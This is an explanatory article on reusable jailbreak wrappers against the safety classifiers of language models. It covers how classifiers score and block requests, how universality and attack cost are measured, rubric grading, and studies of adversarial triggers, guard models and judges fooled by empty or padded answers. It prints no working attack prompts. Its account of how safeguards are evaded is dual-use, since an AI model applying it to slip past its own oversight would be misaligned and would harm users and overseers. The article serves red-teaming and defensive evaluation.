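# Reusable attack wrappers against the safety classifiers of language models

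## What is a universal wrapper, and what does it attack?

Companies that offer large language models to the public train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with making a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network. Users keep finding phrasings and framings, known as jailbreaks, that get the model to answer anyway. Developers have therefore added safety classifiers, which are separate models that score the text going into or coming out of the first model and block what looks harmful. The model that a classifier protects is called the guarded model.

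Attackers then turned to the classifiers. Many of their tricks have to be reworked for each new request, but a universal wrapper is surrounding text or framing that gets many different harmful requests past the classifier, so whoever finds it can reuse it. Much of the public evidence on such attacks comes from red-teaming, which is the authorised attempt to break a system in order to measure and improve it.

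### The path of a request

Suppose a student asks a guarded model why she should never mix bleach with ammonia. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a design built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which her question goes first to an input classifier. This classifier reads the whole prompt and produces a score, in effect an estimate of the probability that the prompt is harmful. If the score is above a set limit, the system blocks the request. Otherwise the guarded model begins to write, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, though its own safety training may still lead it to refuse.

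While the guarded model writes, an output classifier estimates at every token, from the text so far, whether the complete answer will be harmful. The system stops the answer as soon as that estimate crosses its limit. The student gets a full reply only if both checks stay below their limits.

When an output classifier stops an answer midway, the user can still read the text already on the screen. Sharma and colleagues took the answers to about 10,000 jailbreak attempts and cut off each flagged answer at the point where the output classifier fired. In 117 cases, the text before the cut was already harmful. Software bugs can also let text through after an answer is flagged. In an earlier test, one participant seemed to have beaten the system completely, but the team then found a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

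A later system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaces the two separate checks with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it, because some answers seem harmless without the question. The system also screens traffic first with a classifier that needs less computing. In one version, a small model screened all the traffic and passed about a tenth of it to a larger model for the decision. In the final version, the first screening is done by a linear probe, a small classifier that uses the guarded model's internal activations.

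Released products follow the same outline. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, automated checks run on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, two of the company's 2026 models. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. A blocked request may go to a less capable model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a comparable stack for its Astra model, with refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and later offline detection of abuse. A wrapper that defeats the classifiers still faces the other layers.

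### Scores, thresholds and errors

The threshold is the limit at which the system blocks a request, and any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless request that the system blocks, and a false negative is a harmful one that it lets through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports a false positive in which the question "What is protein?" made Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model, though the same question later went through.

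Lowering the classifier's threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more ordinary traffic. The prototype that Sharma and colleagues gave to their red-teamers refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. A later version with a narrower scope raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the refusal rate, the share of ordinary traffic that the classifier blocks, to 0.05%.

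In practice, the threshold depends on how many false positives ordinary users will tolerate. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the input and output classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed caps on false positives. One cap allowed blocks to rise by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats. An attacker only has to get a request's score below the threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and a bare harmful request scores 0.97, a wrapper that lowers the score to 0.49 is enough, even if the request still looks suspicious.

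Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while retraining the classifier can reduce both by making it rank requests more accurately. For example, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic launched the model with a wide "safety margin", blocking a band of questions that were very probably benign. Anthropic then rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it, which cut biology-related hand-overs to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally flags harmful content, but does not say how often it misses such content.

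### Payload and wrapper, universality and transfer

The payload, p, is the harmful request that an attacker wants answered. The wrapper, w, is the text or framing around it, and w(p) is the complete message the attacker sends. By definition, w does not depend on p, so the attacker can replace the payload without changing the rest of the message.

That condition matters because a complete set of answers can come from several separate attacks, as a public contest that Anthropic ran in February 2025 shows. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that participants tried to extract detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded model. Four participants, one of them a team, obtained all eight answers, but Anthropic judged that only one had used a universal jailbreak. Another was a borderline case because the participant had to feed in parts of one answer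 and substantially rework the attack for some other questions.

Universality and transfer are separate properties. A wrapper is universal if it works for many different harmful requests against the same target. It transfers if an attacker develops it on one classifier or model and it also succeeds on another. A wrapper can open one company's system to every question in a domain and fail everywhere else, and an attack tailored to a single question can work on a dozen models. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the two under separate headings in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, but also records a case where they occurred together. Researchers working on image recognition found small "universal perturbations", fixed patterns that cause errors when added to most images, and the same patterns also misled networks of other designs.

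Universality has a simple formal measure. Let D be a domain of payloads, such as questions about chemical weapons, and draw p at random from it. Then

U(w) = P(the classifier passes w(p), and the guarded model returns a useful harmful answer).

Where the system also checks outputs, "passes" has to cover the answer as well as the request. The probability splits into two factors:

U(w) = P(pass) × P(useful answer, given a pass).

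In a hypothetical test of a wrapper w on 100 payloads, the classifier lets 90 through, and 30 of those 90 draw a useful answer. The evasion rate is 90%, but U(w), the share of all payloads that draw a useful answer, is 0.30. One tester could truthfully report a 90% success rate and another 30%. Only the evasion rate determines whether w is a universal wrapper. A universal jailbreak needs a high U(w) against all the safeguards together, though testers differ on how high.

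The second factor can be small because the guarded model has to understand the disguised request, comply with it, and still reason well, and heavy disguise makes all three harder. Cunningham and colleagues took two attacks that had got past earlier classifiers and applied the same disguises to GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without disguise, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would score about 25%. The gap between the two attacks should still worry defenders, because it suggests that attackers can find disguises that impair the model less.

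Sharma and colleagues found the same effect in a different way. They gave a sample of their red-teamers' prompts to a model with no safety training and no classifier, and only about 16% produced an answer detailed enough to count as harmful. They suspect that the red-teamers had changed the meaning of the questions while trying to evade the classifiers.

### What the attacker can see

How hard it is to find a wrapper depends on what the attacker can learn about the target. Attackers are in the best position when they have the classifier's weights, the numbers that define it. NIST calls this white-box access. They can then compute directly which changes to a text would lower its score, and can work offline, unobserved. Defenders test under this assumption because it approximates the worst case.

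An attacker without the weights may still be able to submit text and read the classifier's score, which shows whether each change helped and by how much. If the classifier returns only block or pass, the attacker learns far less, because a near miss looks the same as a hopeless attempt. Even so, NIST notes that recent black-box techniques of this kind often need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Much of that work concerns images, where an attacker can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount, whereas text can change only in discrete steps and has to keep its meaning.

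Users of released systems can usually see only whether a request was blocked. Someone using Fable 5, for example, sees a notice that the model has switched, but no score. Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, including those its biology classifier stops, so attackers pay for the feedback they get from those blocks. Anthropic says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks.

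The attacker with the least access has no contact with the target while developing the wrapper, so they build it on a substitute model and rely entirely on it also working on the target.

Access to the guarded model is separate from access to the classifier. When a developer publishes a model's weights, attackers can retrain the model or run it without a classifier, so they have little need of a wrapper. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on testing at the UK AI Security Institute, reports much less progress in safeguarding such models. Knowledge of the design also matters, because an adaptive attacker builds the attack against a defence they know. Sharma and colleagues put their red-teamers partly in that position by describing the system's architecture to them. They also told the red-teamers which of their submitted answers were detailed enough to count. A real attacker without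 expertise would have to find that out by following the instructions and seeing whether they worked.

### Why reuse matters

A single harmful answer is seldom enough to do serious damage. Sharma and colleagues argue that a non-expert attempting something like a chemical weapon would need detailed and correct help at nearly every stage, and could not tell a right answer from a wrong one. They illustrate this with a deliberately simple model of a project whose N steps must all succeed. With an unguarded language model, each step succeeds 95% of the time. For the guarded one, they take their best red-teamer's results as typical. Each answer then has a 60% chance of being fully detailed, which again gives 95% success, and a 40% chance of being half-detailed, which gives 50%. The probability of success per step is therefore 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

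Over 50 steps, the unguarded project succeeds about 8% of the time (0.95 to the 50th power) and the guarded one succeeds about twice in a million attempts. Direct multiplication gives a roughly 36,000-fold reduction, while Sharma and colleagues, who sample from the model, put the median reduction at about 100,000-fold.

They offer the model as an illustration. Its weakest assumption, and the one that matters for wrappers, is that success at each step is independent. A universal jailbreak removes that independence, because an attack that works on the first question will probably work on the rest. If an attacker has an independent 60% chance of success on each of ten questions, the chance of succeeding on all ten is 0.6%. That rises to 60% if the 60% is instead the chance of having one attack that works on every question.

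Reuse also changes the attacker's costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that breaking the system for one particular question costs $200 in time and fees, while finding a universal jailbreak costs $2,000 and each use costs $1.

| Answers needed | Separate attacks | One reusable attack | Reusable attack, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $200 | $2,001 | $2,001 |
| 10 | $2,000 | $2,010 | $201 |
| 40 | $8,000 | $2,040 | $51 |
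| 200 | $40,000 | $2,200 | $11 |

The reusable attack becomes cheaper than separate attacks at the eleventh answer. Even if it fails on 8 of 40 questions and the attacker breaks those one at a time, the total is $3,640, less than half the price of 40 separate attacks. Anyone the attacker shares it with pays only the $1 per use. A company that detects and blocks the attack within ten answers eliminates the saving.

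The cost of finding a universal jailbreak varies greatly between models. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates this cost for an attacker using the non-profit's own automated toolkit. For xAI's Grok 4.5, the estimate was $24 for a jailbreak in the cyber domain and $58 for one that worked in every domain tested. The testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI warns that an expert could probably do better.

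An attack's danger depends only partly on its breadth. In its draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks, Anthropic scores breadth alongside the capability an attacker gains, the effort needed to use the technique and how easy it is to obtain. A broader technique rates higher, partly because it is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. But assessors can still raise the rating of a narrow or unreliable technique if a single output is serious enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

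## When does an attack count as universal, and how is that measured?

No wrapper works on every conceivable payload, so testers have to decide what share is enough to call one universal. They also have to decide what counts as an answer, how many tries the attacker gets, and what to conclude when a search finds nothing. Testers differ on all four. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models.

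### Where testers draw the line

Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as a prompting approach that reliably gets past the safeguards on the "vast majority" of queries in a domain and draws out highly detailed harmful information, but they give no percentage. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues restated the definition with "a majority" instead, which would be at least five questions in a set of eight.

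Both teams set a higher standard in their experiments, requiring a single attack to answer every question with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Sharma and colleagues used ten questions, and Cunningham and colleagues used eight. Cunningham and colleagues also counted attacks that came close, calling any that answered more than five of the eight a "high-risk vulnerability".

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the rankings of the non-profit FAR.AI, sets the threshold for a universal attack at success on 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The report gives this as "greater than 75%" in one place and "at least 75%" in another. The final test uses 72 requests per domain, so the difference matters only for a wrapper that succeeds on exactly 54.

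The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before and after release, also searches for universal jailbreaks. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a universal jailbreak as a general way of getting around a model's safety rules, but gives no numerical threshold.

Suppose a wrapper draws detailed answers to six questions out of eight:

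| Test | Successes needed out of eight | Result for six |
|---|---|---|
| A majority of questions | 5 | Passes |
| High-risk vulnerability | 6 | Passes |
| More than three quarters | 7 | Fails |
| All questions | 8 | Fails |

Under FAR.AI's other wording, "at least 75%", the same wrapper would pass.

A strict test makes a defence look stronger because fewer attacks meet it. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' campaigns, red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities, but only four yielded answers to all eight questions. The other nine could still be dangerous in the hands of someone who can find the missing answers elsewhere. For a project with many steps, the ideal test would measure whether an attack covers the steps the attacker cannot manage alone. Requiring answers to a fixed share of questions is a substitute for that test.

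Results on small sets of questions also depend a good deal on luck. A wrapper that works on 90% of the questions in a domain will work on all eight of a random sample only 43% of the time (0.9⁸). One that works on just half the domain has about a 14% chance of working on six or more of the eight. On FAR.AI's 72 requests, it would almost never reach the same proportion, which is 54.

The choice of questions also affects the result. Of the 113 reports that red-teamers sent to Sharma and colleagues, only four answered the hardest question at half detail, while more than 30 answered the easiest. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of their eight questions partway through their series of campaigns, so they tested later systems on a partly different set.

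### Grading the answers

Red-teaming produces too many answers for experts to judge whether each one is harmful enough to count, so most testers use rubric grading. In the version that Sharma and colleagues developed, a model without safety training first answers each target question. A language model then makes a rubric by listing the key details in those answers. A grading model gives each answer a red-teamer submits one point for every listed detail it contains. If unguarded answers to a question average 10 points, a submitted answer needs 5 to count as a success.

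The results depend heavily on the pass mark. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions when an answer needed only half the detail of an unguarded model's. When Sharma and colleagues required the full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. For a separate automated test, they required an answer to cover only a quarter of the topics in an unguarded answer and at least two distinct harmful topics.

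Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful red-teaming reports mainly exploited the grading rubrics, which rewarded detail. Some red-teamers reworded the question until it was close to harmless, and others drew out very long answers that collected points through volume. The team concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggested. They also acknowledged that their rubrics had trouble separating ordinary knowledge from information that would help an attacker.

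FAR.AI's grader adds two checks meant to catch such cases. An answer must comply with the request, stay on the attacker's original topic and contain at least half of the harmful details in the rubric. To test the grader, FAR.AI's red-teamers labelled 600 answers by hand. The grader passed 2.3% of the answers they judged to be failures, but it rejected 23.6% of those they judged to be successes. None of the labellers was an expert in the subjects, so they judged whether an answer was specific enough for an expert to check and did not verify that it was correct.

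Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula that connects such errors to the reported result:

measured rate = (share of true successes caught) × (true rate) + (share of failures wrongly passed) × (1 − true rate).

With FAR.AI's figures, a wrapper that actually works on 80% of requests would score 0.764 × 0.8 + 0.023 × 0.2, or about 62%, which is below the 75% threshold. It would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, the grader missed 20 of 60 true successes, so even a wrapper that worked on every request would average only about 67%. These misses may partly explain why FAR.AI's random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four current models.

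This calculation assumes that the errors fall evenly on all wrappers. They evidently do not, since hundreds of wrappers met the threshold in other domains and a few met it for biology on an older model. Still, the errors are mostly in one direction, so FAR.AI's counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues accept that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but argue that this does not change how the models compare.

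Comparisons between models suffer when a grader makes different errors on each one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time. The grader is 80% accurate on both but more lenient with one, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. They therefore recommend that testers report a grader's errors separately for each system and each kind of attack.

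The requests can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly forbidden political requests from an earlier study and judged that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such a set is weak evidence that a model is unsafe. FAR.AI had two outside experts rate each of its 180 more technical requests, partly to remove any that had an innocent reading.

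### What a bypass is worth

Detailed answers can still be wrong. Checking them is difficult when the subject is weapons, because testers have no safe answer key and outsiders seldom have access to an unguarded version of the model. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training models to refuse harmless questions with easily verified answers, in subjects such as mathematics and biology. They then attacked those refusals and graded the answers. Across many attacks, models that had been made to answer were less accurate than before the refusal training, a loss the team called the jailbreak tax.

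As *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) sets out the measure, the tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attacker fails to recover:

tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when the attack succeeds) / original accuracy.

On this scale, the two attacks that cut Claude Opus 4's GPQA Diamond score from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3% have a tax of 34% and 56%, respectively. These figures understate the damage because they count correct guesses as recovered ability. Guessing would score 25%, and the first attack removed about half of the model's advantage over that score, while the second removed about 85%.

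By this measure, a wrapper could pass every test of universality and still give its user unreliable help. But the tax varies with the attack and the model, and it may be shrinking. Timm and colleagues cite *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that the tax disappears as models become more capable, and conclude that developers cannot rely on it for safety. FAR.AI's own leaderboard does not yet measure the tax.

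### Hours, queries and dollars

Testers have found a way past nearly every safeguard, so many now ask how much work a bypass takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) reports vulnerabilities in every system the Institute tested, and a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart.

Hours of work are an easily understood measure, but they are hard to count accurately. Sharma and colleagues estimated them from usage logs, counting the blocks of time in which each participant was active and adjusting the total to match participants' survey answers. The average estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The paper's headline figure of "over 3,000" hours comes from the cautious, lower end of that range. Even so, Sharma and colleagues warn that participants may have overstated their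 hours.

An expert can also do more in an hour than a novice can, and the target matters too. Davies reports that the Institute's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model for a narrow set of biological requests, and that a model's robustness varies a lot from one domain to another.

Queries are simpler to count, and Cunningham and colleagues use them for their main measure, the number of high-risk vulnerabilities found per thousand queries. But a query count gives a careless attempt the same weight as a carefully computed one. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) instead measured the computation behind each attempt. On Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, an attack that uses the model's own weights to search for effective text needed an average of about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per request to reach a 50% success rate. An attack that tried a handful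 of ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion to reach the same rate.

Ehghaghi and colleagues also point out that a success rate measured with a fixed budget of queries doesn't show how many queries the attack needed. If an attack breaks one model on the first try and another only on the tenth, it scores 100% against both in a test that allows ten tries, although the second model took ten times as many.

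The cost of an attack in dollars depends heavily on the assumed attacker, even though it looks like the most concrete measure. Timm and colleagues assume an attacker who tries wrappers one at a time, tests each on eight requests, and runs a full test of about 100 requests only on those that succeed at least half the time. The expected cost is the price of one attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts per wrapper and the number of wrappers tried before one passes. They adjust it upwards when the successful wrappers are near-copies.

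For Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, this method gives a cost of $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick screening. FAR.AI publicised a figure of $24 for the same model and domain, which is the total spent on testing divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The highest figure is about 40 times the lowest, but all three methods rank the models in the same order. The estimates are therefore better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay.

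### What repeated attempts do

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same request can fail once and succeed the next time. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because a published comparison gave one attack 392 attempts at each request and a rival attack only one. The first scored 89% and the rival 31%. In their own experiment, they sent harmful requests without any jailbreak to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each with the randomness turned up. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests.

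Retries also affect whether a wrapper looks universal. A wrapper with a 50% chance of success on each of eight questions gets answers to all eight about 0.4% of the time with one try per question, and 78% of the time with five. Retrying helps only if something changes between attempts. A classifier that gives the same text the same score will keep blocking a prompt it has blocked once, although it may let through an answer that the model words differently. Each blocked attempt also gives the developer another chance to notice the attacker.

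The average success rate does not show how much retries will help. If one set has ten payloads that each succeed 10% of the time, and another has one payload that always succeeds and nine that never do, both sets have a single-attempt success rate of 10%. After 50 attempts at each payload, an attacker can expect to have succeeded at least once with over 99% of the first set but only 10% of the second.

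Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this observation into a forecasting method. They describe the spread of success probabilities across payloads with a standard statistical curve, the beta distribution. For large N, it follows that

share of payloads still unbroken ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C and α depend on the attack, the model and the grader. If α is 0.4, for example, ten times as many attempts leave about 40% of the previously unbroken payloads standing. When many payloads are almost impossible to break, α is small and extra attempts achieve little.

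The team tested the method with three kinds of attack on two models, using 159 harmful requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler extrapolation. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts, which means that a test allowing only one attempt can misidentify the greater threat. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that made random changes to spelling and capitals did worse than a trained attack model on the first attempt but better by the fifteenth.

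### What a failed search can show

Testers often report that they found no universal jailbreak. If n independent trials all failed, and each had the same probability p of success, one can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which comes from setting the chance of n failures in a row, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5% and solving for p. The limit is about 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000.

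FAR.AI's toolkit drew 1,000 wrappers at random for each model, and none was universal against the two most robust models. By the rule of three, fewer than about 0.3% of the wrappers the toolkit can produce would pass the same test. But the toolkit can produce more than 100 million, so about 300,000 of them could still pass. FAR.AI used the same rule to estimate that breaking these models would cost at least about $14,200, assuming about three successes where the testers saw none. This lower limit applies only to an attacker who searches at random.

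The rule is even weaker when a set has few questions. A wrapper that fails on all eight questions in a set could work on as much as 31% of the domain, and one that works on all eight might work on as little as 69%.

Human red-teaming does not fit the rule because people learn from their failures and share ideas, which means their attempts are not independent. A new idea can also succeed where thousands of variations on an old one failed. In one campaign described by Cunningham and colleagues, participants in the bounty programme submitted 569,000 queries without finding an attack that got answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and substantial effort.

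Finding one successful attack is not much more informative than finding none. The final system in that paper had one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, so its observed rate was almost four times lower. Even if the vulnerabilities were found independently, two equally robust systems would show a gap at least that large in the newer one's favour about 15% of the time.

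### The choice of denominator

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that "attack success rate" usually means the share of harmful requests for which some attack succeeded, not the share of attacks that succeeded, and that papers often leave the definition unclear. A made-up test shows how much the possible figures can differ. Testers try each of ten wrappers five times on each of eight questions, making 400 attempts in all. One wrapper works on six of the questions, succeeding on two of five tries at each. Another works on the other two, succeeding on four of five tries at each. The remaining eight wrappers never work.

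| What the testers count | Result |
|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 20 of 400 (5%) |
| Wrappers that answer all eight questions | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Wrappers that answer more than five | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Questions the best wrapper answers | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Questions that at least one wrapper answers | 8 of 8 (100%) |

A developer could correctly announce that 95% of attacks failed and that no universal jailbreak emerged, and a critic could correctly reply that every question was answered. The 75% figure is the most relevant to the danger of reuse, because it describes what a single wrapper can do for anyone who obtains it. However, an attacker who has both working wrappers can get all eight answers.

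The denominator can also depend on whose attempts are counted. Cunningham and colleagues count queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries blocked, since others may have been using their free access for ordinary work. Including everyone would have lowered the measured rate of vulnerabilities per query without any change in the classifier.

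## What is the evidence that one wrapper can mislead a classifier on many inputs?

The evidence begins with image recognition, several years before chatbots. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single faint pattern that would change the label a neural network gives to almost any photograph. Their definition has the same form as a wrapper's evasion rate. Let k(x) be the label that the network gives to image x, and let v be the pattern. With x drawn at random from natural images, v is universal if

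P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the share of failures that the tester accepts.

The team computed a pattern for each of six networks from 10,000 training images, about ten for each of 1,000 categories. No pixel value could change by more than 10, while the largest value in an image averages about 250. The altered photographs therefore looked normal to people. The team then added each pattern to 50,000 images not used to compute the patterns. Between 78% and 94% of the labels changed, depending on the network.

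The team compared computed and random patterns of equal overall size on one network. The computed pattern changed 85% of the labels and the random ones only 10%, so the effect was not just fragility to any disturbance. A pattern computed for another network from only 500 training images, fewer than one per category, still changed over 30% of the labels on new images, so close resemblance between the training and test images does not explain the result either.

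Retraining one network on images that carried such patterns helped only a little. A newly computed pattern still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7%. After a second round of retraining, the rate was 80.0%.

Text is harder to attack because nobody can change a word imperceptibly. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) therefore looked for short sequences of visible words that would mislead a classifier when placed before any input. They had full access to the models, tuned the sequences on one part of each dataset and measured the effect on another. For a classifier that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, adding one word cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 46%, adding three cut it to 29.1%, and adding ten cut it to 13%. The team excluded words that express approval or dislike, because those would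 have changed what the review said.

Their most dramatic result, on models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, is harder to interpret. On pairs where it does follow, one added word reduced accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55%. But several of the most effective words were negatives, and adding a negative to a sentence can change the correct answer. On pairs that contradict each other, the best words the team found lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model. An addition can therefore work on nearly every input of one kind even when nothing comparable exists for another kind.

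Researchers have found similar weaknesses outside images and text. *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) lists attacks on systems that transcribe speech or recognise speakers.

### Chat models and the first guard models

Zou and colleagues showed in 2023 that added text could make chat models break their safety policies on many different requests, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026). *PRP* (2024) used universal perturbations to get harmful answers past open guard models, which are safety classifiers anyone can download.

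Wallace and colleagues made their triggers universal by tuning them on many examples at once. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025) found in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* that this may be unnecessary. Attacks they tuned on a single harmful request often worked on others, even though they weren't tuned to do so. According to the paper's 2024 version, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, the best of 50 attacks developed on Llama 2 worked on 92% of the harmful requests. An attacker might reach that rate after trying all 50, but a typical attack from the batch would do worse. These attacks also targeted a chat model's trained refusals, and a separate classifier may behave differently.

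A high success rate across many requests is weaker evidence if the requests resemble each other. AdvBench, Zou and colleagues' test set, became a common source of payloads. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a set of 520 distinct harmful behaviours, but *HarmBench* (2024), which merged requests with the same meaning, counts 58. If a wrapper succeeds or fails on all versions of a behaviour together, the set amounts to 58 independent trials, and the margin of error around a 50% success rate is about 13 percentage points instead of 4. The test may also include paraphrases of the entries a wrapper was tuned on.

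Success rates on chat models also depend on how reliable the judge is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) audited 6,642 answers that one automatic judge had classed as harmful, and human labellers rated 1,437 of them harmful and the rest harmless. The audit also tested four other judges, including two open guard models, on attacked models' answers, and on average they did only slightly better than chance. Attacks that generate many variants and keep the one the judge scores highest gained the most from the judge's mistakes. The sample left out answers that the first judge had classed as harmless, so it shows how much that judge overstates success but not how often it misses harmful answers.

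This problem affects the findings on chat models much more than those on classifiers. A tester can learn whether a wrapper evades a classifier just by reading the classifier's verdict, but still needs to know that the payload is harmful and that the wrapper has not made it harmless.

### Graders that accept empty answers

Automatic judges are classifiers too. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied graders that decide whether an answer is correct by comparing it with a reference solution. They submitted ten answers with no content, some of them a single punctuation mark, to questions from five collections. Qwen2.5-72B, an open general-purpose model, marked these answers correct 66.8% of the time on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time on average and 53.6% of the time for the worst combination of answer and collection.

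Zhao and colleagues then trained a grader on 160,000 graded answers plus 20,000 empty opening sentences marked as wrong. The fair comparison is with an existing grader trained from the same base model on the same 160,000 answers.

| Grader | Average false positive rate | Worst false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without the extra examples | 1.1% | 11.5% |
| With the extra examples | 0.1% | 2.9% |

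The retrained grader agreed with human graders about as well as the older one did, so it had not simply learned to reject more answers. Retraining helped, but much less than a comparison with Qwen2.5-72B would suggest. The test was also easier than the one for images. Zhao and colleagues kept the ten test answers out of the training data, but they used the same ten before and after retraining, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a new pattern against each retrained network.

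An empty answer replaces a payload instead of surrounding it, so it is not strictly a wrapper. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing one in *Know Thy Judge*. They gave four open safety classifiers 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers from language models in three versions: unaltered, with unrelated harmless text added, and rewritten in another style. The table gives the share of harmful answers that each classifier missed.

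| Classifier | Unaltered | Harmless text added | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 28% | 2% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 12% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 90% | 70% |

WildGuard had the best score on unaltered answers, but with the added text it called all 100 answers in the small test set safe. The same text did not change how many harmful answers HarmBench's classifier missed. A different addition raised no classifier's miss rate by more than two percentage points, so extra text alone is not enough to mislead a classifier. People who relabelled the rewritten answers agreed with the original labels at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had not removed the harm.

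WildGuard's collapse also shows that agreement with human labels on ordinary text is poor evidence of robustness. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about general-purpose models used as safety judges. Apologetic or wordy phrasing could sharply shift the preferences even of judges that otherwise agreed well with people.

### Current tests of open guard models

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cover many more guard models. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 of them on 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, and the harmful prompts included ten attack strategies. Performance was measured by F1 score, which falls when a classifier misses harmful prompts or flags harmless ones. Scores ranged from 40% for the first Llama Guard to 91% for the larger version of PolyGuard. Three language models set the labels by majority vote, and people intervened only when no model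 in the majority could quote a passage to support its verdict. A high score therefore means agreement with those three models, which may make the same mistakes as the classifiers.

Guard models do much worse on new prompts than on public ones. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. The most accurate model, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 91.0% accurate on the public prompts but only 33.8% on the new ones. Young suspects that guard models have learned the public collections, perhaps because the prompts were in their training data.

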